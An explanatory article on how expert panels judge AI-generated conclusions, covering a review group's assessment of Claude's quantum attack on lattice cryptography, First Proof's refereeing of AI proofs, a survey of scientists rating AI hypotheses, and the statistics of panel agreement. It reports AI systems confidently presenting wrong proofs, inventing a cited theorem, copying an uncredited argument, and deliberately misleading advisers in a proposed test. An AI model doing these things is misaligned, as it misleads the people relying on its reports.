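# Expert panels and incentive design for evaluating AI-generated conclusions

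## What an expert panel is and what it is asked to judge

An expert panel is a group of people with relevant expertise who each judge the same claim or set of claims. Academic journals and research funders have relied on panels for decades. AI systems now produce proofs, hypotheses, diagnoses and forecasts faster than specialists can check them, and companies and governments increasingly need someone to tell them whether to believe an AI system's conclusions. A conclusion here is any claim that an AI system presents as true or well supported.

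One such conclusion became public in November 2026. An internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack lattice cryptography, a family of encryption schemes designed to withstand such computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use the kind of lattice that the attack targets. Martin (2026) reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching the network company Cloudflare. The question for a panel was therefore whether the attack endangers the standards that people use now.

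Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication. They belonged to a new panel of 21 academic and industry researchers, who serve in a personal capacity, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the panel's joint answer, appeared on 30 November and concluded that the attack does not currently threaten the two standards. Even against their weakest versions, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 operations. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations and are already impractical.

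### Three kinds of conclusion

The panel answered several questions in that short statement, and each could be settled in a different way. Forecasters call the settling of a question its resolution. An outcome, a measurement, or a judge whom everyone agreed on beforehand can resolve a question. Once it has resolved, people can score the earlier answers.

Some conclusions can be checked now. Proofs are the clearest case, followed closely by calculations. Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, so a panel doesn't need to judge whether the steps follow. Checking that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the sentence in the paper takes a separate comparison, which Martin notes AI models had done by the time of publication. Estimating the cost of running the attack against ML-KEM is also a calculation, which the panel did with the help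 of AI models.

*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) points out that formal verification does not necessarily establish the security implications that people draw from a result. In the lattice case, each lattice has k structured components of size n. For a fixed k, the running time of the new attack grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, which is much slower growth than cryptographers had believed possible. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get higher security by raising k, so a theorem about what happens as n grows can be correct and still have little bearing on them.

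Other conclusions, such as forecasts and untested hypotheses, can be checked later. The Cryptography Incident Review Group thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack in the near future, but left open whether those improvements would make the standards easier to break. A practical break would settle that question immediately, but after ten years without one, a pessimist could still say it was coming. A question with a deadline can be resolved either way, for example "Will anyone publish, by the end of 2028, an attack on ML-KEM that requires fewer computational resources than the best one known today?"

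Some questions will never have an agreed test that settles them. The panel strongly recommended that standards bodies give priority to additional cryptosystems of diverse design, "even at some cost in efficiency". Engineers can measure the lost efficiency precisely, but deciding how much to give up for diversity is a judgement about which risks to carry. Two cryptographers who agree on every measurement may still differ on it. Judging the value of a research programme raises the same difficulty, as does judging most philosophical claims.

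A single questionnaire can ask for more than one kind of judgment. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a survey in which scientists read hypotheses related to a paper of their own, some rephrased from the paper and some proposed by AI. They judged each hypothesis for novelty, empirical feasibility and probability of being true. An experiment could eventually settle whether a hypothesis is true. Novelty is harder to classify, because a literature search can show whether anyone has published the same idea, but each scientist must decide how different an idea has to be to count as new.

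How often an AI system is right also seems to depend on the kind of conclusion. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name, which reads papers and analyses data for up to 12 hours and then writes scientific reports. They took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists mark each one "Supported" or "Refuted" after doing their own analysis or literature search, without access to the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The scientists supported 85.5% of the statements based on data analysis, 82.1% of those drawn from the literature, and 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The last figure represents only 11 of 19 statements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. A gap in this direction is to be expected, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on panels, because human opinion is most needed on interpretive statements, which are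 the hardest to check by rerunning code.

One response is to admit only testable claims. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an evaluation of Kosmos in radiation biology, requires every AI claim to be testable and falsifiable, and treats it as a preliminary hypothesis until it has passed a test. The evaluation tested claims by comparing them with null models, which show how impressive a result would look if there were no real effect. This is sound advice for empirical science, but it doesn't help a standards body decide how much efficiency to give up for diversity.

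### Bias, noise and what averaging removes

Panellists make two kinds of error, bias and noise, which need different remedies. Bias is error in the same direction across judgements. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same.

Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, and three experts put it at 14, 16 and 18. Their errors are 4, 6 and 8. Squaring these gives 16, 36 and 64, and the average of the squares, the mean squared error, is 38.67. Now split it up. The experts' mean answer is 16, which is 6 too high, so the bias is 6 and its square is 36. Around their own mean the experts scatter by −2, 0 and 2, and the average of those squares, the variance, is 2.67. The two parts add up to the whole:

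mean squared error = bias² + variance

38.67 = 36 + 2.67

This holds for any set of answers. If t is the truth, m is the mean answer and x is one expert's answer, the expert's error x − t equals (x − m) + (m − t). When we square this and average over the experts, the cross term 2(x − m)(m − t) averages to zero because deviations from the mean do. The average squared error is therefore the variance of the answers plus the squared bias.

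Averaging the panel's three answers removes the 2.67 but leaves the 36. A different three experts would have produced a slightly different mean. A larger panel reduces this chance variation, but not the error its members share. If a thousand experts all tend to overshoot by 6, their average will overshoot by 6 too.

A second panel might answer 4, 10 and 16 when the correct answer is 10. Two of its three members are off by 6 and the variance is 24, so the panel looks badly divided to an outsider, but its average is exactly right. The outsider would probably have preferred the first panel because its answers are closer together, and would have ended up with a less accurate estimate. Anyone can see scatter from the answers alone, but measuring bias requires the correct answer, which nobody has for a question that never resolves.

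Reliability and validity are older terms from the study of measurement that describe similar ideas. Reliability is the degree to which the same question gets the same answer again, whether from the same person on another day or from an equally qualified colleague. Noise reduces it. Validity is the degree to which the answers track what the question is about. Bias reduces validity, but even a highly reliable panel can have low validity if it measures something else, such as how well a hypothesis is written when the convenor wanted to know whether it is true.

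Where panellists give probabilities, calibration also matters. It is the match between the probabilities they state and how often the events happen. About 70% of the claims to which a calibrated panellist gives 70% turn out true. Calibration is useful, but a panellist can be calibrated without being able to tell good statements from bad ones. For example, 79.4% of the 102 Kosmos statements were accurate across all three types, so a panellist who assigned 79.4% to all of them would have been perfectly calibrated without distinguishing any statement from another.

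### When nobody can verify the answer

Ozzie Gooen, who runs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, came to the problem of expert panels through forecasting. Forecasting platforms mostly pose questions with clear answers, such as who will win the next election, but many questions people care about have no clear answer. Gooen's examples were how much value an organisation has created, and how effective research on AI safety is compared with research on biological risks. An expert panel could judge such questions, but people would need a way to know how far to trust the panel to be accurate, precise and understandable.

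He began with two worries that are narrow enough to study. The first is inconsistency over time. If the most respected philosopher gives wildly different answers on different dates about moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, it is hard to put much weight on any one answer. The philosopher's belief may even be stable while the answers vary by chance. The second worry is that people understand terms differently. An expert who means one thing by "transformative AI" will mislead readers who take it to mean another, even if the expert has made no mistake.

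Inconsistency is a matter of reliability, and one can measure it without knowing the truth by asking the same question again and comparing the answers. That makes it a sensible place to start, but a philosopher who gives the same wrong answer every year passes the test. Mismatched terms cause more varied problems. When panellists understand a term differently from one another, the result looks like disagreement about the world. When they share a meaning that their readers do not, no one can detect the problem from the answers alone.

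One critic thought Gooen was trying to rescue questions that people should drop. Gooen had compared the task to predicting how good a film will be. The critic replied that "goodness" is at best a label for a set of specific measures, such as ratings, revenue and awards, and suggested working with those instead. In the critic's view, the only advantages of vague questions are that they are short and easy to remember, and people with a stake in the answer will interpret them in whatever way suits them. To compare AI safety with biological risk, one could ask for the probability of human extinction within a century, then for the same probability if a million dollars went to one field, and again if it went to the other. The critic also doubted that a group of experts could work well without something like a market to discipline it.

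That proposal has a problem of scale, which was raised in another contribution to the exchange. Suppose the risk of extinction from AI is about 0.1 and a grant changes it by about 0.000001. A forecaster whose estimates vary by one percentage point then makes errors ten thousand times as large as the effect. Averaging reduces this noise only by the square root of the number of forecasters. Bringing it down to the size of the effect would take about a hundred million independent forecasters, so the question is useless even though it is precise.

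Gooen agreed that people should ask many specific questions, but replied that precise definitions are difficult to write, especially when several groups must accept them, and that almost any measure of value remains somewhat vague. With films, he was content to predict what reviewers would say. Similarly, a panel could agree to judge, at a set date, how much value an organisation had created, and forecasters could predict its verdict. The vague question would then resolve to the panel's opinion, so if the panel is biased, forecasters will be rewarded for predicting that bias.

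Another suggestion in the exchange was to ask judges for ratios, such as how many times as much value one organisation produced as another. This cancels only biases that multiply every figure by the same factor. If a judge doubles both values, the ratio is still correct. But if the true values are 10 and 20 and a judge adds 6 to each, the ratio becomes 26 to 16, or about 1.6, instead of 2.

The critic is right about motivated readers, and a convenor should use a good measure wherever one exists. But someone still has to judge whether the measure captures what mattered in the vague question it replaces. No list of benchmarks can replace that judgement for the trade-off between efficiency and diversity in cryptography.

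### Learning from questions that do resolve

It may be possible to test the methods people use to answer such questions even if the answers themselves cannot be checked. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden argued for experiments to find out which arguments, and which ways of breaking a question into parts, help people reach the truth in areas where verification is hard, and which mislead them. The experiments would use forecasts that resolve within one to twelve months, which is long enough to require real reasoning and short enough to soon show which reasoning worked. People could then apply the lessons to questions whose answers won't be known soon, provided humans can understand those lessons. An example of an understandable lesson is that arguments from analogy tend to do badly.

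Finnveden proposed two sorts of trial. In one, people and AI systems try to forecast as well as they can. In the other, a team sets up the AI to be as subtly misleading as possible, and the experimenters check whether the people it advises notice. He also saw reason to start early, since experiments on people have to wait for the forecast events to happen. Researchers can in principle train an AI only on old data and test it on past events, but people already know what happened in the last three years.

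The weak point is assuming that a procedure that works in one domain will work in another. Finnveden expected that results might differ between a technical question, such as whether a piece of code contains a backdoor, and a politically charged one, such as what would follow if the United States made a particular deal with China. No experiment can directly confirm that a procedure works on questions that never resolve. But experimenters can test in stages how well a procedure transfers, by choosing it on questions that resolve within a month and trying it on ones that take a year, or by moving from software questions to political ones. If a procedure fails these tests, there is little reason to trust it on questions that never resolve.

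A panel's convenor has four tools. They can reward panellists for accuracy, and they can reword the questions so that every panellist interprets them the same way. They can also change the procedure, for example by having panellists write down their answers before they talk to each other. Finally, they can keep the answers and score them once the outcome is known. A convenor can change the wording or procedure for any question, but rewards and later scoring require either the correct answer or a proxy for it.

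## Three expert panels that judged machine-generated work

Three panels in 2026 used these tools very differently. One graded mathematical proofs, another rated scientific hypotheses, and the third advised on what a discovery in cryptography means for people who rely on encryption. As far as their published accounts show, none paid members according to how accurate their judgements were.

### First Proof's referees

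In the First Proof project, research mathematicians test how well AI systems can prove statements that come up in ordinary research. It began in February 2026 with ten problems that the organisers had solved but not published. Anyone could try them for a week, and the organisers did not grade the attempts. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, OpenAI's chief scientist believed that at least six of the company's proofs had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians then found possible gaps in at least one of the six. In the organisers' own trial, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten problems, and two were correct.

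According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, the organisers also found some submitted solutions nearly impossible to vet, and sometimes couldn't tell how much mathematicians had guided the AI. For the second batch, in June, they ran the AI systems themselves and recruited experts to grade the results. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Mathematicians contributed ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages, refereed by another expert. Four AI systems built on publicly available models then had 24 hours to solve all ten without human help.

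The problem authors suggested referees from their own fields. After several rounds of invitations, the editors had three referees for each problem, 30 in all, who met at Harvard for two days. Two or three referees graded each solution, depending on how intricate the editors thought it was. They graded 39 solutions instead of 40 because ProofCouncil, a system built mainly at ETH Zurich, returned nothing on one problem after a series of server errors.

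This way of choosing referees finds people who can follow the argument, but it also favours people whom the author knows and whose taste the author may share. That matters little when they judge correctness, but more when they judge novelty and style. At least one author seems to have refereed solutions to his own problem. Richard Schwartz had adapted Problem 2 from his published theorem about paper Möbius bands. One reviewer complained that a solution cited other papers but not "mine", and the missing paper was Schwartz's.

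Under the conflict-of-interest rule, the problem authors agreed not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September 2026. Abouzaid and colleagues describe no equivalent rule for referees. Each referee received modest research funding, but the editors and directors took none. The money came from unrestricted donations by companies whose systems First Proof had considered testing. Anthropic and OpenAI had both donated, and one of the four systems tested was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

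Blinding limited the harm such ties could do. The editors gave each solution a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and only they knew which system had written it. A referee who wanted to favour OpenAI would have had to guess which solutions were OpenAI's. But the referees knew that all the solutions came from AI, so blinding could not remove a general bias for or against AI.

#### Four grades and a rule for hard cases

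Referees gave the greatest weight to correctness, and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. They chose from four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any remaining disagreement is about style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that takes significant work to repair;
- reject, for a strategy that nobody can clearly salvage.

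Some referees asked where the boundaries between grades lay. For a solution with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine a mathematician with the relevant knowledge fixing it. The grade was minor revisions if the referee was confident enough in the fix that nobody would need to review it, and major revisions otherwise. The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations were.

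That second rule affected the grades of at least two solutions. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 2 followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places, down to the labels, without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission for this immediately. The solution got minor revisions, which counts as a pass. A solution to Problem 7 also got minor revisions because its arguments were correct, although the reviewers agreed it was unfit to publish. A pass in this batch therefore means that the mathematics is right or nearly right, and is little evidence of whether a journal would publish it.

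Referees could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, but the editors instructed them to make their own judgements. The editors then read all the reports and issued one verdict per solution. When two referees split between flawless and minor revisions on ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 1, the editors chose minor revisions. ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 relied on a "fact" that the cited papers did not contain. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but agreed that finding one would take substantial work. They debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the answer, and the editors rejected it. That debate seems to go beyond clarification, so the referees may not have followed the rule strictly. First Proof published the reports along with the solutions, so readers who disagree with a verdict can see how the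 editors reached it.

#### What the referees found

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Of the individual solutions, five were essentially flawless, twelve needed minor revisions, three needed major revisions, and the editors rejected nineteen. ProofCouncil received passing grades on six problems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a system from UCLA on five each, and a system from Princeton, which had partly malfunctioned, on one.

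Some of the rejected solutions show why the panel needed specialists. On Problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro deduced the answer from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. On Problem 5, about random processes, it used a cited result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", a technical phrase that allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues thought a non-expert would have trouble finding that error. They also report that the solutions tended to treat routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. A reader who takes detail as a sign of care would trust these solutions too much.

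Even in mathematics, the panel sometimes had to decide what counts as an answer. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities p a certain inequality always holds. The human solution proved it only for p below 10^−46, using a connection to a famous conjecture. ProofCouncil missed that connection, but it proved the inequality for p = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and for another family of values. It also found counterexamples for almost every p above 1/3. Neither solution covers every p. All three referees judged ProofCouncil's work new and recommended minor revisions.

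Before the test, Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who contributed Problem 8, also estimated that a sufficiently advanced AI system had a 60–70% chance of finding the right construction and a 40–50% chance of verifying it clearly and correctly. None of the four systems passed. One failure cannot show that a forecast near even odds was wrong, but if every author had stated such probabilities, First Proof could also have scored the experts' forecasts.

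#### The October results

The June systems are no longer the best available. First Proof ran a third batch in October with five systems and about 30 referees (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten new problems, and a new version of ProofCouncil, built largely on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine. *Third Batch* reports that each problem was solved by at least one system, if citations and exposition are set aside. The GPT-6 Astra run cost $36, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June.

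The two batches contained different problems, which limits the comparison. If a system had a 50% chance of solving each problem, its score out of ten would typically vary by about 1.6 either way between batches by luck alone. OpenAI's improvement from five to seven is therefore weak evidence by itself, though nine out of ten would be very unlikely for such a system.

First Proof changed its grading so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, instead of giving a single grade that mixed them. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

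The other change was to penalise wrong answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct, and a declined problem scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a system that is right with probability p expects p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 from answering, so it should answer only if p is above one half. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined five problems and solved three of the other five. Such a penalty spares referees from reading proofs in which the system has little confidence. The referees faced no penalty for a wrong grade.

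### Scientists rating ideas about their own papers

For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), the survey of AI hypotheses mentioned earlier, Bao, Wu and colleagues recruited a far larger panel by asking each member to do much less. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before formal publication) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted the scientific puzzle behind each paper, its context and the authors' hypotheses. Other models then proposed their own hypotheses from the puzzle and context alone. Bao and colleagues discarded passages that came too close to revealing the authors' ideas.

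Bao and colleagues sent each author five AI hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another. Authorship of the paper was the only qualification, and a good one, since few people know more about the question. 6,749 scientists took part, about one for every 18 preprints. Respondents resembled non-respondents on every observed characteristic, but they may have differed in unobserved ways, such as how curious they were about AI. The main text and methods mention no payment.

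The scientists rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on four scales: conceptual novelty, empirical feasibility, probability of being true, and how favourably they viewed adopting it. They first had to pass a comprehension test on what the scales meant. Bao and colleagues also removed responses that looked careless, such as those completed in under two minutes with identical ratings throughout (the average time was 15 minutes). These checks excluded 22.1% of responses and left 25,139 complete sets of ratings. An unsupervised survey needs some filter like this, and the exclusions show how much noise may come with a large sample. But a comprehension test can't establish that two scientists who both understand the word "novel" would apply the same standard when rating novelty.

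#### Preference for the familiar

The clearest finding about the panellists is that they preferred ideas that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance with software that turns each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. They compared ratings given by the same scientist, so a generally generous or harsh rater could not produce the effect. Scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more probable and feasible, but less novel. They were also more willing to adopt similar ideas, even when the statistical model held their quality ratings constant.

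Part of this apparent bias may be knowledge. The scientists had usually tested their own hypotheses before they posted the paper. If the data supported them, a similar hypothesis really is more likely to be true, and a good judge should rate it higher. The extra willingness to adopt similar ideas is harder to defend, because it remains after the model accounts for how probable the scientist thinks the idea is. But a scientist may also be more willing to adopt a familiar idea because they have the right equipment for it.

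Across the whole sample, senior scientists were slightly less willing to adopt AI ideas, with willingness about 0.16 points lower at the top of a field's citation ranking than at the bottom. Seniority did not affect ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability. Its effect on willingness was strongest in social science, where scientists of all ranks also rated the AI hypotheses lowest for quality. A convenor may therefore get a more negative answer from senior people by asking "Would you pursue this?" than by asking "Is this true?"

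#### The missing outcomes

The scientists rated each hypothesis for its probability of being true. Bao and colleagues used these ratings as the ground truth for judging everything else, and they report no later test of whether the hypotheses were true. The study therefore can't show whether the scientists were right.

Someone could still test a sample of the hypotheses and check whether those with higher ratings turned out to be true more often. Measuring calibration would be harder, because a rating of 7 out of 9 is not a probability unless the question defines it as one.

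Bao and colleagues also gave three AI models the same instructions as the scientists and compared the ratings. No model's ratings had a correlation with the scientists' above 0.35 on any scale, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the human ratings. The models bunched their scores in the upper middle of the scale, and urging them to use the extremes barely helped. The models were poor at predicting the scientists' ratings, but here too, outcomes are needed to determine whether they were also worse than the scientists at picking out true hypotheses.

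The weak correlation is also poor evidence about current models, because it comes from models that are generations behind the systems that First Proof tested in October 2026. The three judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, all from the first half of 2025, and the 26 models that proposed hypotheses date from about 2025 or earlier.

Bao and colleagues got better predictions by training a small model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. When shown two biology hypotheses that the same scientist had rated, it correctly picked the one rated more novel 69% of the time. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace a panel with a machine, but a model trained to reproduce a panel's ratings will also learn its biases, including any tendency to overrate ideas like the scientists' own.

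### The cryptographers' review group

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, which assessed Anthropic's attack on lattice cryptography in November, is a standing group of specialists whose work is closer to advising than grading. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT. The Block also reported that some members have industry ties, including Justin Thaler, a research partner at the investment firm a16z, and Chris Peikert, chief scientific officer at the cryptocurrency company Algorand. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, drew public attention to the group's website and said the group was independent and not an Anthropic group.

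Much less is public about this panel's procedure than about First Proof's. The day before the assessment appeared, Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found that the Cryptography Incident Review Group's website did not specify how the group chooses incidents, how it publishes findings, or whether it has any formal authority. In its assessment, the group did not say who had selected its members, whether anyone paid them, or whether they had voted or disagreed. It also did not name the members Anthropic had briefed in advance. MeriTalk attributed the verdict to a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, but far fewer may have studied the papers closely.

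#### Judging consequences

Because the proofs had already been checked in Lean, the panel could concentrate on what the theorems mean in practice. *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that the attack's running time rises exponentially with the number of structured components in a lattice. The danger to practical encryption may therefore depend strongly on whether someone can improve that part of the attack. Lean can confirm the formula for the running time, but it can't show whether someone will find a faster attack.

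The panel's advice was further removed from anything a computer could check. It recommended that organisations continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level each application can support, and combine schemes that rest on different mathematics. It advised against waiting because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources than the new attack requires, so delay would leave people with the weaker protection.

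Anthropic instead emphasized that the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind both standards use, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. The panel did not state how confident it was that the standards would survive the improvements it expected. A probability with a date would have been more useful to a reader deciding how much to spend on alternatives.

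No proof checker could verify another of Anthropic's claims, that it had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack mainstream lattice systems. Lean can verify an attack that exists, but not that a search for attacks was thorough. An unsuccessful search is more reassuring the harder the searchers looked. The panel urged AI companies to disclose what they had tried, which systems had withstood attack and how much effort they had spent on each. Peikert had made a similar request in an opinion piece ten days earlier. An outsider can't tell whether the other panelists already agreed with him or he persuaded them.

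#### A week to find, a month to check

Earlier discoveries by Claude show how much work machine-checking can save. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. One was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The other was on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of the usual ten. This attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier ones.

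The HAWK attack was easier to check than the AES attack because people could run it from start to finish. Anthropic illustrated this advantage with a similar attack on another cipher, which researchers can test by choosing a random key, running the attack and seeing whether it recovers the key. Nobody can do that for the AES attack, which requires the encryptions of 2^105 chosen messages, so the researchers had to follow the argument. The model found the attack in one week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

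Those researchers were not cryptographers, so they spent several hundred hours learning enough of the field to validate the attack and write the paper. Specialists would presumably have been faster, but they are few, and Anthropic expected that human researchers could become the bottleneck as models produce more results. The lattice attack can't be run either, since it needs quantum computers that do not exist. Without a proof in Lean, two weeks might have been too short for the panel even to establish that the theorem was true.

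A Lean proof can still differ from the proof in the written paper. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof did not match the paper's, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought that the Lean code did contain a solution, and OpenAI said that its models might have produced two different proofs. So even when a Lean proof establishes a theorem, a mathematician who reads the paper to learn why the theorem holds can be reading an argument that no computer has checked.

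The volume of results makes this comparison hard to do by hand. In October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems at once. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 solutions in June. At that rate, 372 solutions would require nearly 300 referees.

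Originality and importance need judgement as well. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes a review form on which reviewers assess both separately from correctness and compare the Lean statement with the theorem in the manuscript. In one case the checks of the proof were favourable, but novelty and attribution still required a separate judgement. Schwartz's experience with Problem 2 shows why this is necessary, because a proof checker would have accepted the uncredited copy of his argument as readily as the original.

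### What each design can tell a reader

First Proof gives the firmest answers of the three, but to the narrowest question, which is whether a particular proof is right. Readers can rely on specialists who worked blind, and can check the proof themselves if a referee seems mistaken. The pass rate is harder to interpret because the problems were probably harder for AI than a random sample of small research problems. Before the June test, the problem authors tried their problems on several models and discarded two problems that were too close to published results. None of the models solved any of the remaining ten. Abouzaid and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can come up with interesting conjectures, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

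The survey by Bao and colleagues is good at detecting leanings that no small panel could reveal. First Proof, with two or three referees per solution, could not have measured an effect of seniority as small as 0.16 points. The survey is much less useful to a scientist deciding whether to believe one particular hypothesis, because the ratings come from someone who wrote the paper behind it. That person is the best-informed judge available, but also the one most attached to a rival idea. A convenor could separate the effects of knowledge and attachment by asking other specialists in the field to rate the same hypotheses, then testing some of those hypotheses.

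On the day the news broke, the cryptographers gave advice on what to do, which the other two panels did not. Readers can be reasonably confident in their assessment of the present danger because it rests largely on a calculation that others can repeat, and researchers at Cloudflare concluded a day later that the attack would need quantum hardware far beyond what exists. The forecast of improvements and the recommendation to pay for more diverse systems rest on the members' judgement, and the joint statement doesn't show how much they differed. If all 21 members had written down their own estimates before drafting the statement, the group could have published the spread without delaying the advice.

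## What agreement among experts shows

If the 21 cryptographers had published separate estimates, readers would have learned how closely the estimates agreed, but not whether they were accurate. People often use agreement as a substitute for accuracy because they can measure agreement without knowing the right answer.

Disagreement between experts puts an upper limit on their average accuracy. If two referees give opposite verdicts on 14 of 100 proofs, one of them must be wrong about each of the 14. They make at least 14 errors in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy can't exceed 93%. Agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two referees who agree on all 100 proofs could be wrong about every one.

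### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two judges give the same answer. It can be high by chance alone if both judges give the same answer to most items. Suppose two referees each pass 90% of the proofs they read and agree on 86%. Two people who each passed 90% at random would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most agreement beyond chance that was possible:

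kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

(0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa is so low here because the referees seldom fail the same proofs. Out of 100 proofs, both referees pass 83 and both fail 3, and each fails 7 that the other passes. So when one referee fails a proof, the other passes it seven times out of ten. That is a poor result for a panel whose job is to catch bad proofs, even though the referees agree on 86% of proofs overall.

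If each referee had passed half the proofs, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 86% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.72. A low kappa may therefore mean only that bad items were rare, so a convenor should report the raw agreement and the pass rates alongside kappa.

Even specialists can agree only weakly when they judge human work. In 2014 and again in 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected about three quarters of those the other accepted, so the committees agreed more than they would have by chance.

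For ratings on a scale, a weighted version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Another common measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters + leftover variance)

When one rater is consistently more generous than another, the ICC falls but the ordinary correlation between their scores does not. Suppose one rater gives three hypotheses scores of 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. The second rater's scores are always one point higher, so the correlation is 1. The variance between hypotheses is 1, the variance between the raters' means (3 and 4) is 0.5, and there is no residual variance, so the ICC is 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67.

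None of these measures can detect a mistake that the raters share. If both raters overrate well-written hypotheses, the effect of good writing counts as variance between items and raises the ICC.

### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Averaging works best when panellists' errors are independent. Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two judges correlate at r. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by n². There are n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ²:

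variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, the variance is σ²/n, so doubling the panel halves it. If r is above zero, the variance never falls below rσ², however many judges join. With r = 0.3, ten judges have a variance of 0.37σ², the same as 1/0.37, or about 2.7, independent judges. Even a much larger panel with the same r can't match more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for each panel.

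| Judges on the panel | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Correlated errors also make a panel look more certain than it should. A shared error moves every answer in the same direction without adding to the spread between them. If each judge's error has variance σ² and any two judges' errors have correlation r, the sample variance of the answers will average only (1 − r)σ². With ten judges and r = 0.3, an estimate based on the spread would put the variance of the panel's average at 0.07σ² instead of 0.37σ², making the margin of error less than half as wide as it should be.

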